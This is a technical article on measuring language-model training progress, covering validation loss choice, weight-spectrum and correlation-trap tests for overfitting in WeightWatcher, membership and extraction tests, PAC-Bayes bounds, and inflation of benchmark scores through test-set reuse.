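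To check the prediction, they trained two models on 2 trillion tokens each. One used the predicted batch size of 16 million tokens and a learning rate of 7.8 × 10^−4. The other used half that batch size and a learning rate recalculated to match, 5.5 × 10^−4. Halving the batch size raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%, which should not have happened if the predicted size had been close to the best one.

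That gain is small, but the results on individual benchmarks support it. The model with the smaller batch did significantly better on ten benchmarks, worse on one and about the same on 48. With 59 tests at the 5% level, about three significant differences would appear by chance, and they would go in both directions. The prediction was probably wrong about the batch size, the learning rate or both, but the test couldn't show which.

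To find out whether the validation text was to blame, the team ranked models by loss on several datasets and compared each ranking with the models' ranking by average benchmark score:

| Text used to measure loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

Yandex's account gives no formula for this agreement score, so the 42% is hard to interpret. If it is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, guessing would give 50%, so held-out training loss did worse than guessing. If it is a rank correlation, guessing would give about 0%, and 42% means weak agreement. Either way, the other datasets did far better.

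The datasets also gave different predictions for the best learning rate. No dataset was clearly the best, so Yandex averaged the predictions from several of the strongest. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the predicted learning rate rose from 5.1 × 10^−4 with the original validation set to an average of 8.2 × 10^−4, with a standard deviation of 2.1 × 10^−4 between datasets. The increase is 60%, but the new prediction is also uncertain, and the old value is only about 1.5 standard deviations below it.

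Yandex used the higher rate for its main run. The loss had spiked in an earlier attempt at the rate its scaling law predicted, and the team had to add a penalty on very large internal values to keep training stable. The benefit seems to have been modest. In a separate test on 2 trillion tokens, replacing the baseline settings with those from the scaling laws raised the average score across four groups of benchmarks from 68.6% to 69.1%. Mathematics scores rose 3.3 points and programming scores fell 1.3. The comparison was with the baseline settings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the validation text.

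### Why loss can rank models both well and badly

Loss ranks models more reliably when their losses are further apart. Suppose each 0.1-nat drop in loss goes with a 2-point gain on a benchmark, and scores typically fall 1 point above or below this trend. Two models whose losses differ by 0.5 nats should differ by 10 points, so loss will almost always put them in the right order. If their losses differ by only 0.02 nats, the expected difference is 0.4 points, and loss will get the order right only about 61% of the time.

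Gadre and colleagues' models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so their losses covered a wide range. Models that differ only in learning rate or batch size usually have much closer losses. The losses were similarly close for the eight versions of one small model in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, where the version with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy. Lourie and colleagues also use the range of losses to explain why a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models but a clearer one in Gadre's, whose losses varied more.

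The models' similarity can't fully explain Yandex's result, though. Three kinds of validation text reached at least 87% agreement with the benchmarks, whereas none would have done much better than chance if the models had been too similar to rank. Even if selecting those sets inflated the figures somewhat, loss on the held-out training documents was probably measuring the wrong thing. Average loss on a web-heavy corpus depends mostly on predicting ordinary prose, while Yandex's benchmarks test facts, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

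Loss on held-out text from the training mixture is a good measure of progress within one run, and of the effect of model size and training length when the mixture is fixed. It is less reliable for judging small changes to the training recipe. It can rank different mixtures in the wrong order, even when the difference in loss is large, because each mixture has its own relation between loss and ability. It also gives little warning of damage that appears only after fine-tuning.

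### Writing new validation text

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, tried to find one validation loss that would work across different mixtures and architectures. Their method uses language models to write validation text about the knowledge that benchmarks test. The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, divided 16 benchmarks into six areas: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. They then built a validation set for each area in four steps:

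1. A language model reads the benchmark questions and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they need. From a question about why central banks raise interest rates, it might extract "inflation" and "borrowing costs".
2. A search program looks for passages about each concept in FineWeb, a large web corpus.
3. A second language model removes passages that are only loosely related.
4. The first model rewrites and expands the remaining passages into new texts, with questions, analyses and solutions at several levels of difficulty.

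The result was 86,102 texts. For each area, the team fitted an S-shaped curve connecting a model's loss on these texts to its average benchmark score:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, and α and β are fitted constants. At a loss of β, the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, or 62.5% for questions with four options.

Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to open models from several developers, including Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The average squared error across all settings was 0.00151, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 percentage points. This is a close fit for models with such different training data and architectures. But the error was measured on the same models used to fit the curves, which is an easier test than predicting the score of a new model.

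The rewriting mattered. For the knowledge area, the team compared the full method with two shortcuts:

| Validation text | Typical error of the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions with the right answers filled in | 8.5 points |
| Web passages found by the search, without rewriting | 4.8 points |
| Full method | 2.6 points |

To test the effect of changing the training data, they trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. They measured ordinary validation loss and *SuperValid* loss every 25 billion tokens. After the change, the relation between ordinary validation loss and benchmark scores shifted abruptly, so the same loss corresponded to a different level of ability. The relation between *SuperValid* loss and scores stayed nearly the same. This stability is probably the method's most useful property, because developers increasingly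 change the data mixture during pretraining, but the evidence for it comes from a single run.

The new loss also fell smoothly with compute in a series of models with 10 to 324 million active parameters, which suggests that developers could fit a scaling law to it and judge a run against the predicted curve. The team compared models by loss per token, although the models use different tokenizers. Using bits per byte instead would be an easy fix and would remove most of the effect of the tokenizers.

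### Weighting tokens and combining losses

Another approach keeps the original validation text but counts some tokens more than others. Suppose a short solution to a mathematics problem has nine ordinary tokens and one that gives the answer. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on each ordinary token and 3.0 on the answer, while model B has 2.2 and 1.5. The plain average is 2.10 for A and 2.13 for B, so A looks slightly better. If the answer gets half the total weight, the weighted loss is 2.50 for A and 1.85 for B.

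*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes a way to learn token weights from benchmark scores. A language model assigns a weight to each token in the validation text. A program then computes each test model's weighted loss, fits a curve from that loss to the benchmark scores, and adjusts the weights to make the curve's predictions more accurate.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed curve, to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves.

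Learned weights may not carry over to new data, though. Sun and colleagues trained three models with different architectures and mixtures, and learned token weights from two of them. Even with the weights, ordinary held-out loss did not consistently track benchmark scores across all three. Three runs are too few to settle the question, and the team was testing a rival to its own method.

Developers can also predict scores from several separate validation losses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, used this method to choose between three training mixtures. One was heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in instruction-style examples. The team trained 33 small models, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on each mixture and measured their loss on ten validation sets. They fitted a scaling law to each loss and extrapolated it to models with up to 31 billion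 parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens.

They then converted the predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, using a regression that ignores losses that don't help. The regression also used a model's loss on its own generated answers, an easily computed indication of how sure the model is about a question. They fitted the regression on earlier models trained on other mixtures.

| Mixture | Measured score, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted score, 31 billion parameters |
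|---|---|---|
| Heavy in web text | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Heavy in instruction-style examples | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The mixture that did best in the small runs was therefore predicted to do worst in the large one, and the team chose the web-heavy mixture for its production models. The reversal is plausible, since Mohri and colleagues also found that broader text gains an advantage as compute grows. But the target run used about 340 times as many tokens as the largest run used to make the prediction, and the team did not train large models on the rejected mixtures, so it remains unknown whether the ranking really reverses at that scale.

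The number of validation sets may also matter. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), a formula that accurately predicts benchmark scores from losses needs over 200 of them. The data for such a formula are easy to collect, because every checkpoint of a run gives another pair of losses and scores. However, checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred separate models.

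### Predicting scores without the loss

Developers use loss partly because small models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues make the benchmarks easier instead. They give a model part of the worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and gradually increase the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the help and the size of the model, so a single formula can cover them. Setting the help to zero in that formula gives a prediction of accuracy on the original benchmark.

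On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with 10^23 operations scored 25.9%. The hint-based method predicted this score to within 3 points from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

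This approach avoids having to choose which text to use for the loss, but it requires worked solutions or a stronger model, and each prediction applies to only one benchmark. Developers still need a loss to monitor a run from hour to hour.

### Does this only fit the method to the benchmarks?

When validation text is chosen for its agreement with benchmarks, as in Yandex's approach, part of that agreement could be luck. Suppose a developer ranks five models and tries 20 validation sets that have nothing to do with ability. Each set has a 4% chance of putting at least nine of the ten pairs of models in the right order. There is about a 57% chance that at least one set does so, which would let the developer report 90% agreement or better. Yandex's account doesn't give the number of models or candidate sets, so readers can't do this calculation for its 94%. The code sets are the most exposed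 to this problem because the team explicitly selected them for agreement with programming benchmarks.

Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of what users need, and a validation loss selected to match them will then miss the same things. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that *SuperValid*, which starts from benchmark questions, may inherit their gaps. If benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, loss on benchmark text will also be misleadingly low.

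How much this matters depends on what the developer uses the loss to decide. Yandex used it to set a learning rate and a batch size. Tuning only two numbers gives a developer little room to fit the peculiarities of particular benchmarks, so the risk there is probably small. The risk is greater when a developer uses the loss to choose training data, because they can keep adding text that resembles the benchmarks, and the loss will keep falling whether or not the model gets better at anything else.

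Some evidence suggests that the better validation sets measure more than resemblance to the benchmarks. In the *SuperValid* comparison, loss on the benchmarks' own questions with the answers filled in fitted scores worst, even though this text was closest to the benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also built one validation set from three mathematics benchmarks and another from only one of them. Loss on the broader set fitted scores better, including scores outside that area of mathematics.

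A stricter test would be to divide the benchmarks into two groups, choose the validation text by its agreement with one group, and measure its agreement with the other. If agreement fell from 94% on the first group to near chance on the second, the choice of text would be overfitted to the first group. Yandex's account of its selection doesn't mention such a test, although a developer who already has the scores and losses could run it without training another model.

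## Can overfitting be detected without held-out data?

Some methods can detect overfitting in small networks without held-out data, but there is little evidence that they work for large language models. People who download a model need such methods most, because developers who publish a model's weights often keep its training data and loss curves private. Users then can't draw a validation set from the same source or be sure that the model never trained on a particular public text.

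Some methods examine only the trained weights. Others examine how a model behaves on its training data, which suits a developer who has that data but would rather train on all of it.

### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. If W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, researchers compute the M eigenvalues of (1/N) × WᵀW. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer stretches inputs in one direction, and the full set is the layer's spectrum.

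If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix would fall in the Marchenko-Pastur range, named after the two mathematicians who derived it in 1967:

lowest eigenvalue = σ² × (1 − √(M/N))²

highest eigenvalue = σ² × (1 + √(M/N))²

With four times as many rows as columns and a variance of 1, the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. With 100 times as many rows, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21, because each eigenvalue averages over more random numbers. Training creates patterns among the weights that push some eigenvalues above the range.

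In trained networks, the density of the largest eigenvalues λ usually falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to λ^(−α). Each time λ doubles, the density falls 16-fold if α is 4, fourfold if α is 2 and twofold if α is 1. A low α therefore means that a few directions dominate the layer.

Charles Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher estimates α for each layer. According to the theory behind it, an α of 2 is ideal, a layer with an α between 2 and 5 or 6 usually generalizes well, a layer above that range has learned little, and a layer below it has overfitted. The estimate is sensitive to where the program sets the start of the power-law tail.

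WeightWatcher also looks for what its developers call correlation traps. It randomly shuffles the weights in a matrix, which keeps every value but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should then fall within the range expected for a random matrix. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that still lies above that range by more than chance fluctuations at the edge would explain.

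### A network that learned and then collapsed

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits to see how these measures change when a network overfits. They ran the training for 10 million steps (2 million epochs) without weight decay, starting from weights eight times larger than usual, which encourages grokking (late improvement on new data).

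The network soon fitted its training images, but its accuracy on 10,000 other images rose much later and peaked at around 1 million steps. Its accuracy on those images then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse anti-grokking.

| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | Low | Highest | About 50% |
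| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The traps distinguish the first column from the last, which is hard to do with training and test accuracy alone. Four other measures changed during the first two phases but gave no clear sign of the collapse: the overall size of the weights, the share of inactive units, the spread of weight sizes, and how much the output changed after the researchers deleted a tenth of the weights.

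The theory predicts an α of 2 at peak accuracy, but the average was 2.9. α fell below 2 only after test accuracy had started to drop, so a developer would have received the warning late. The trap counts also varied widely between runs, with an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 5.6.

With a little weight decay, the first layer still had two traps at the end of training and the second had one, but accuracy on new images fell only slightly. So a network can have a few traps and still perform well. The paper's abstract describes the collapse as accuracy falling back to chance, but the network was still right about half the time, and chance for ten digits is 10%.

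The network seems to have stored particular training images. Before the collapse, the pattern of pixels that most strongly affected the first layer was a smooth ring. After the collapse, it looked like a handwritten 8, and several units in that layer had become recognizable digit templates.

### What causes a trap

A single enormous weight is enough. A column that contains a weight of size a gives the matrix an eigenvalue of at least a²/N, wherever the shuffle puts that weight. This exceeds the top of the random range when

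a > σ × (√N + √M)

The digit network's first layer connects 784 pixels to 200 units, so the limit is √784 + √200, or about 42 standard deviations. The collapsed network had weights as extreme as −14.8 in that layer, while most of its weights were close to zero.

Shuffling removes the arrangement of the weights, so apart from random variation between shuffles, the number of traps can depend only on which values the matrix contains. The test detects a layer with too many extreme weights for its size, which makes the name "correlation trap" a little misleading. This still seems a reasonable warning sign because, as earlier sections showed, a network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its weights long after it has fitted every example.

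Prakash and Martin changed their explanation of the traps during 2026. In February they described the traps as a large shift in the average weight. They then subtracted each layer's average and found nearly as many traps across the network, 36.4, down from 38.2, which rules out a simple shift. When they set the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, 22.8 traps remained.

### Where α misleads

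Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with a small one-layer Transformer that learned addition modulo 113, a task similar to those in which researchers first reported grokking. This model also learned the rule and then partly lost it.

| | Before generalizing | At its best | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

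At peak accuracy, α matched the theory almost exactly. But during the decline, α fell in the digit network and rose here, to 3.89. That is hard to distinguish from the 4.10 measured before the network had learned the rule, and it is within the theory's range for a healthy layer. Prakash and Martin explain that every layer was heavily overfitted throughout this task, and that traps distort the estimate of α. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model could not tell whether this explanation applies to it.

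Traps were the same warning sign in both tasks and in an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2, where they appeared at about the time the test loss began to rise from its minimum. That model learned made-up facts and had to combine them in pairs. For example, if the training text gives a person's employer and that employer's home city, the model should be able to name the city where that person's employer is based.

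### Which traps do harm?

A trap can be harmful, harmless or useful. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified linear model that has c parameters for each training example. Its inputs vary more along one direction than along the others, and γ measures how much more. For c = 4, the extra variation produces a visible outlier in the spectrum when γ is above 2, but it makes predictions worse when γ is below 8 and better when γ is above 8. So an outlier alone can't show whether a model has a problem.

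They propose a way to rank traps without any real data:

1. Remove one trap from the shuffled matrix, then reverse the shuffle to get a slightly edited layer.
2. Feed random inputs to the original network and to the edited one.
3. Measure how much the output probabilities differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

The ranking agreed well with the traps' measured effects on test error. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.85 for 33 traps in the digit network, 0.90 for 31 in the addition network and 0.71 for 51 in the GPT-2-style model. But the divergence doesn't show whether a trap helps or hurts, so a trap that the network needs for its correct answers can also score high. The method can narrow down which traps might be harmful, but telling them from useful ones still takes labeled test data.

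A more direct experiment continued training the collapsed digit network for another 3,000 epochs, in three versions:

| Version | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Start of the experiment | 50.3% |
| Ordinary training | 50.8% |
| Training while shrinking the largest weights | 58.9% |
| Training while removing traps | 64.5% |

This is good evidence that the traps caused some of the accuracy loss. But shrinking the largest weights gave about 60% of the same improvement, and most of the lost accuracy did not return. A similar network with smaller starting weights averaged 89% in its best phase.

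### Readings of large models

In February, Prakash and Martin applied WeightWatcher to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They found what they call an unusual number of layers with α below 2, and suggested that these might hurt performance in unpredictable ways. The later paper reports many traps in both models.

Neither paper shows that traps harm the gpt-oss models. The researchers did not remove the traps and test the result, and the later paper says that the effect on generalization "remains to be tested". Their results also give reasons for caution, because the theory's limits for α failed in the addition task and traps did little damage in the digit network with weight decay. The three networks shown to collapse were all trained on a small dataset for a very long time, whereas a large pretraining run uses most of its text once.

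Martin co-wrote both papers and develops WeightWatcher, the program that supplies the α estimates and trap counts. The researchers ran a good number of controls, including repeated shuffles and different starting scales, but an independent team should still repeat the work before anyone rejects a model because of it. On present evidence, traps in a downloaded model are a reason to test it more carefully on new tasks.

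### Why many earlier measures failed

Researchers had spent years looking for a number that predicts generalization. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 candidates on over 10,000 image networks. The main set contained 2,187 networks, which covered every combination of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay, with three choices for each. All the networks were trained to about the same low training loss, so that training loss couldn't be used to predict which would generalize best.

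For every pair of networks, they checked whether the measure ranked the two in the same order as the gap between training and test error did. Kendall's τ summarizes the results on a scale from −1, if every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, if every pair is in the right order. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
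| The true gap, plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 86% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 74% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.07 | 54% |
| A bound based on each layer's largest stretch | −0.54 | 23% |

Sharpness, which an earlier section linked to damage from fine-tuning, did best. The last measure came from a mathematical bound on test error, yet it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Even a fairly high τ can mean little, because Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on a network's depth, with ties broken at random, would reach 0.36, almost the same as the path norm. They therefore also averaged the results for each setting separately, and on that score the path norm did much better than depth alone.

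A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures in many separate experimental settings. For each measure, it found at least one setting where the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures computed from a trained network are fragile, because changes to training that barely affect the test error can change the measures enormously. One of their main examples is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimizer, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was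 around 0.1 and had no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it rose to between 100,000 and 1 million.

They propose three checks for any new measure:

- It should stay stable when the optimizer or learning rate changes but the test error does not.
- It should settle once the network fits all its training examples. The path norm instead kept drifting, downwards with the first optimizer and upwards with Adam.
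- It should distinguish easy data from hard data. One popular measure gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and color photographs, although the test errors were very different.

Some measures fail because they depend on the size of the weights. In many modern networks, normalization layers cancel the overall scale of the weights, so two networks can make identical predictions even if one has far larger weights. Zhang and Louis prove that two different training schedules can produce such a pair. Any measure based on weight size then gives the two networks different values, although they are effectively the same model.

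The WeightWatcher measures should avoid this problem. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 but leaves α unchanged, and the program rescales the spectrum before it looks for traps. It is less clear whether the measures would pass the other checks. Prakash and Martin varied the starting scale, the random seed and the weight decay, but they used AdamW for both the digit network and the GPT-2-style model. Repeating the experiments with other optimizers would be a useful test.

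Defenders of the older measures reply that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimizer, because the optimizer affects what a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree when the predictions change, but they object to measures that change when the predictions and test error stay the same.

### Routing paths in a mixture-of-experts model

A developer with access to the training data can look at how the model processes it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* does this for OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

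For each training passage, the researchers recorded the sequence of experts it used most in each layer. They measured the distance between two passages by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If two passages use experts "3, 1, 5" and "3, 1, 8" in a layer, their distance in that layer is one. A falling average distance means the model is handling related passages in more similar ways, which the researchers take as a sign that it is learning general patterns. A second measure tracks how smoothly a single passage moves from one layer's experts to the next.

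They computed these measures at up to ten checkpoints and compared them with benchmark accuracy after light fine-tuning. The table gives the correlations. A good measure of either kind should have a correlation close to −1, because distance and loss should both fall as accuracy rises.

| Subject | Routing distance | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.55 |
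| Common sense | −0.98 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | −0.33 |

The evidence that the routing measure is far better is weaker than it looks, because each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had started its steady rise. Almost anything that changes steadily during training, probably including the step count, would correlate well with accuracy over that stretch. The validation texts also came from different collections than the training texts. For mathematics, the model was trained on web pages and validated on competition problems.

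The paper also defines memorization loosely. A passage counts as memorized once its loss falls below a limit and stays close to its final value. In one check on chemistry text, the limits ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 nats per token. At 2.0 nats, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 14%, which is far from verbatim recall.

The late jumps in accuracy that the paper reports also result partly from how the researchers grouped the questions. They grouped benchmark questions by the step at which the model began answering them consistently correctly, so accuracy on each group was bound to jump at that step.

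The study doesn't show that OLMoE overfitted, so it can't show that routing paths would reveal overfitting. Routing paths may be a low-compute way to follow progress between benchmark tests. Dense models have no router, so they would need a substitute for routing paths, and the researchers leave finding one to future work.

### Reciting the training data

An extraction test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words that followed. The test can show memorization directly, but a model can memorize a few passages without being overfitted. A sentence with thousands of copies in the corpus, such as one about wedding ideas in C4, is easy to memorize even for a model that predicts new text very well.

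The result also depends on the prompt. The hyperfitted models described earlier would presumably recite many of their training passages if prompted with the openings, but they rarely copied from those passages when they continued other texts. A user who doesn't know the training data could easily miss the memorization.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training set

A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. The simplest version flags a text as training data if its loss is below some threshold. The test's accuracy is limited by how much the model's losses on training text differ from its losses on unseen text, and the average difference is the generalization gap.

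Suppose document losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the model's average loss is 0.05 nats lower on documents it trained on. A test labels each document as training data if its loss is below a fixed limit, and half the documents are from the training set. Even with the best possible limit, the test labels only about 52% of documents correctly. If the gap were 0.5 nats, it would label 69% correctly. High accuracy on ordinary documents is therefore evidence of overfitting, while accuracy near chance is expected after a healthy one-pass run.

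Overfitting is much easier to detect by comparing average losses than by classifying documents one by one. With 10,000 training documents and 10,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference in the example is about 0.007 nats, so the 0.05-nat gap would be obvious. But this is the ordinary comparison of training and validation loss, which needs new documents. Setting a threshold for classifying individual documents also requires some documents known to be new.

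More refined tests compare each token's probability with what the model would normally give in that position, so that texts don't score high merely because they are easy to predict. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* used one such test, Min-K%++, to look for benchmark questions that OLMoE might have trained on. The researchers found it hard to choose a cutoff, so they removed the 10% of questions with the highest scores. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the same share whether OLMoE trained on all of the questions or none, and the researchers did not measure how many they had identified correctly.

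### Adding random labels

A developer can also add unpredictable examples to the training set and watch for when the model starts getting them right. Suppose the set has two classes, and the developer adds 1,000 examples with labels chosen by coin toss. A model that has learned only the real pattern will match about 500 of those labels. If it matches 900, it has probably memorized about 800 and matched half of the other 200 by luck.

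A similar method works for language models. The developer puts random digits in the training text. A model that hasn't memorized the digits can't average a loss below 2.30 nats per digit, which is the loss from giving each of the ten possible digits equal probability. Any clearly lower loss must come from memorization. The developer doesn't need held-out data because they know exactly how unpredictable the added text is.

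These tests measure memorization but not how much harm it does. Networks can fit random labels completely, yet the same kind of network generalizes well when it trains on real ones. Too many random labels can also make a model worse, as in the experiments with mislabeled photographs. Jiang and colleagues warn that randomizing labels changes the data artificially, so conclusions about such a model may not apply to normal training.

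### Guarantees from compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A generalization bound is a mathematical upper limit on the error a model will make on new data, calculated from its training data. PAC-Bayes bounds are among the most successful kinds for neural networks. The developer first chooses a probability distribution over possible networks, called the prior, without looking at the training data. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution, called the posterior, usually the trained weights plus some random noise. A standard version of the bound is

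test error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

n is the number of training examples, and KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples. Both errors are averages over the noisy networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the single network the developer will use.

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty added to the training error is:

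| KL, in nats | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 32 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 100 percentage points |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, since no error can exceed 100%. A compression bound uses the same idea but replaces KL with the length of a compressed description of the network. A network that fits in a small file can't have stored much about individual examples. But 100,000 nats is only about 18 kilobytes. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters, so the bound would guarantee something only if the description used less than one bit for every 170 parameters.

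Some researchers have compressed trained networks enough to get useful bounds on test error. Zhang and Louis examined a leading method of this kind from 2022 and found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's many errors on its training data. The term for the network's complexity hardly changed with the amount of data, or between easy digits and harder photographs. So the bound was valid, but it did little to explain why the original network generalized.

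They prefer a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would happen to fit the training set. On simplified two-class versions of three image datasets, it stayed close to the true error and ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so two training runs with different optimizers get the same value, and the bound can't show that one of them has overfitted.

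Held-out data gives a much tighter guarantee for far less effort. If a developer tests one finished network on 10,000 held-out examples, a standard formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. Both guarantees assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | Largest model in these tests |
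|---|---|---|---|
| α | Weights | Layers dominated by a few directions | One-layer Transformer; also computed for gpt-oss-120b, with no test of harm |
| Correlation traps | Weights | Extreme weights, which appeared during late collapse | Eight-layer GPT-2-style model; also counted in gpt-oss-120b, with no test of harm |
| Removing traps, with random inputs | Weights and the ability to run the model | The traps that most affect the output | Eight-layer GPT-2-style model |
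| Path norm and similar measures | Weights, and sometimes training data | The generalization gap, unreliably | ResNet-50 |
| Routing paths | Training text, checkpoints and a mixture-of-experts model | Progress on benchmarks | OLMoE, 7 billion parameters |
| Extraction | Training passages, or good guesses at them | Passages the model can recite | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, checked only for copying |
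| Membership tests | Texts to check, and some known to be new | Texts the model probably trained on | OLMoE, used only as a filter |
| Random labels | Control over training | Memorized labels | ResNet-50, used only to study other measures |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Training data and a prior chosen in advance | An upper limit on error, often too high to be useful | ResNet-50 |

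## When does a test set stop being a fair test?

Held-out data give a fair test only if they were not used to build the model, and public benchmarks often don't meet that condition. Developers compare many models on one test and publish the best result, which usually inflates the score by a few points. Public test questions also end up in training corpora, and training on them or their answers can make a score almost meaningless.

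### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a developer has 100 models that would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be, on average, 2.5 standard errors above 70%, or about 73.6%. The model with that score would still get only about 70% on new questions.

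| Equally good models compared | Inflation with 1,000 questions | Inflation with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

These figures are for models that make independent mistakes. Models with similar training tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller. If the correlation between their results were 0.75, the inflation would fall from 3.6 points to 1.8.

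Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set with 36,000 small models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy gave higher scores on every benchmark, but the gain was small next to the variation between random splits of the data. The ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set, but comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was unfair. Thirty random tries is a mild test, though, because developers normally use each result to decide what to try next.

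### When each model depends on earlier scores

Overfitting to a test set through repeated feedback is called adaptive overfitting. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a competition participant could overfit this way without learning anything about the task. The participant repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, then submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission should score about 52.6%, but the majority vote should score about 61%. On other questions, the majority vote would still score only 50%.

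If the models are fixed in advance, the inflation grows roughly with √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions. In this attack it grows much faster, with √(k/n).

The same thing can happen by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input features that are all random noise. The analyst keeps the features that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the 500 that look strongest in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Checking each feature against the held-out set was sensible, but the analyst then used the same set to score the classifier.

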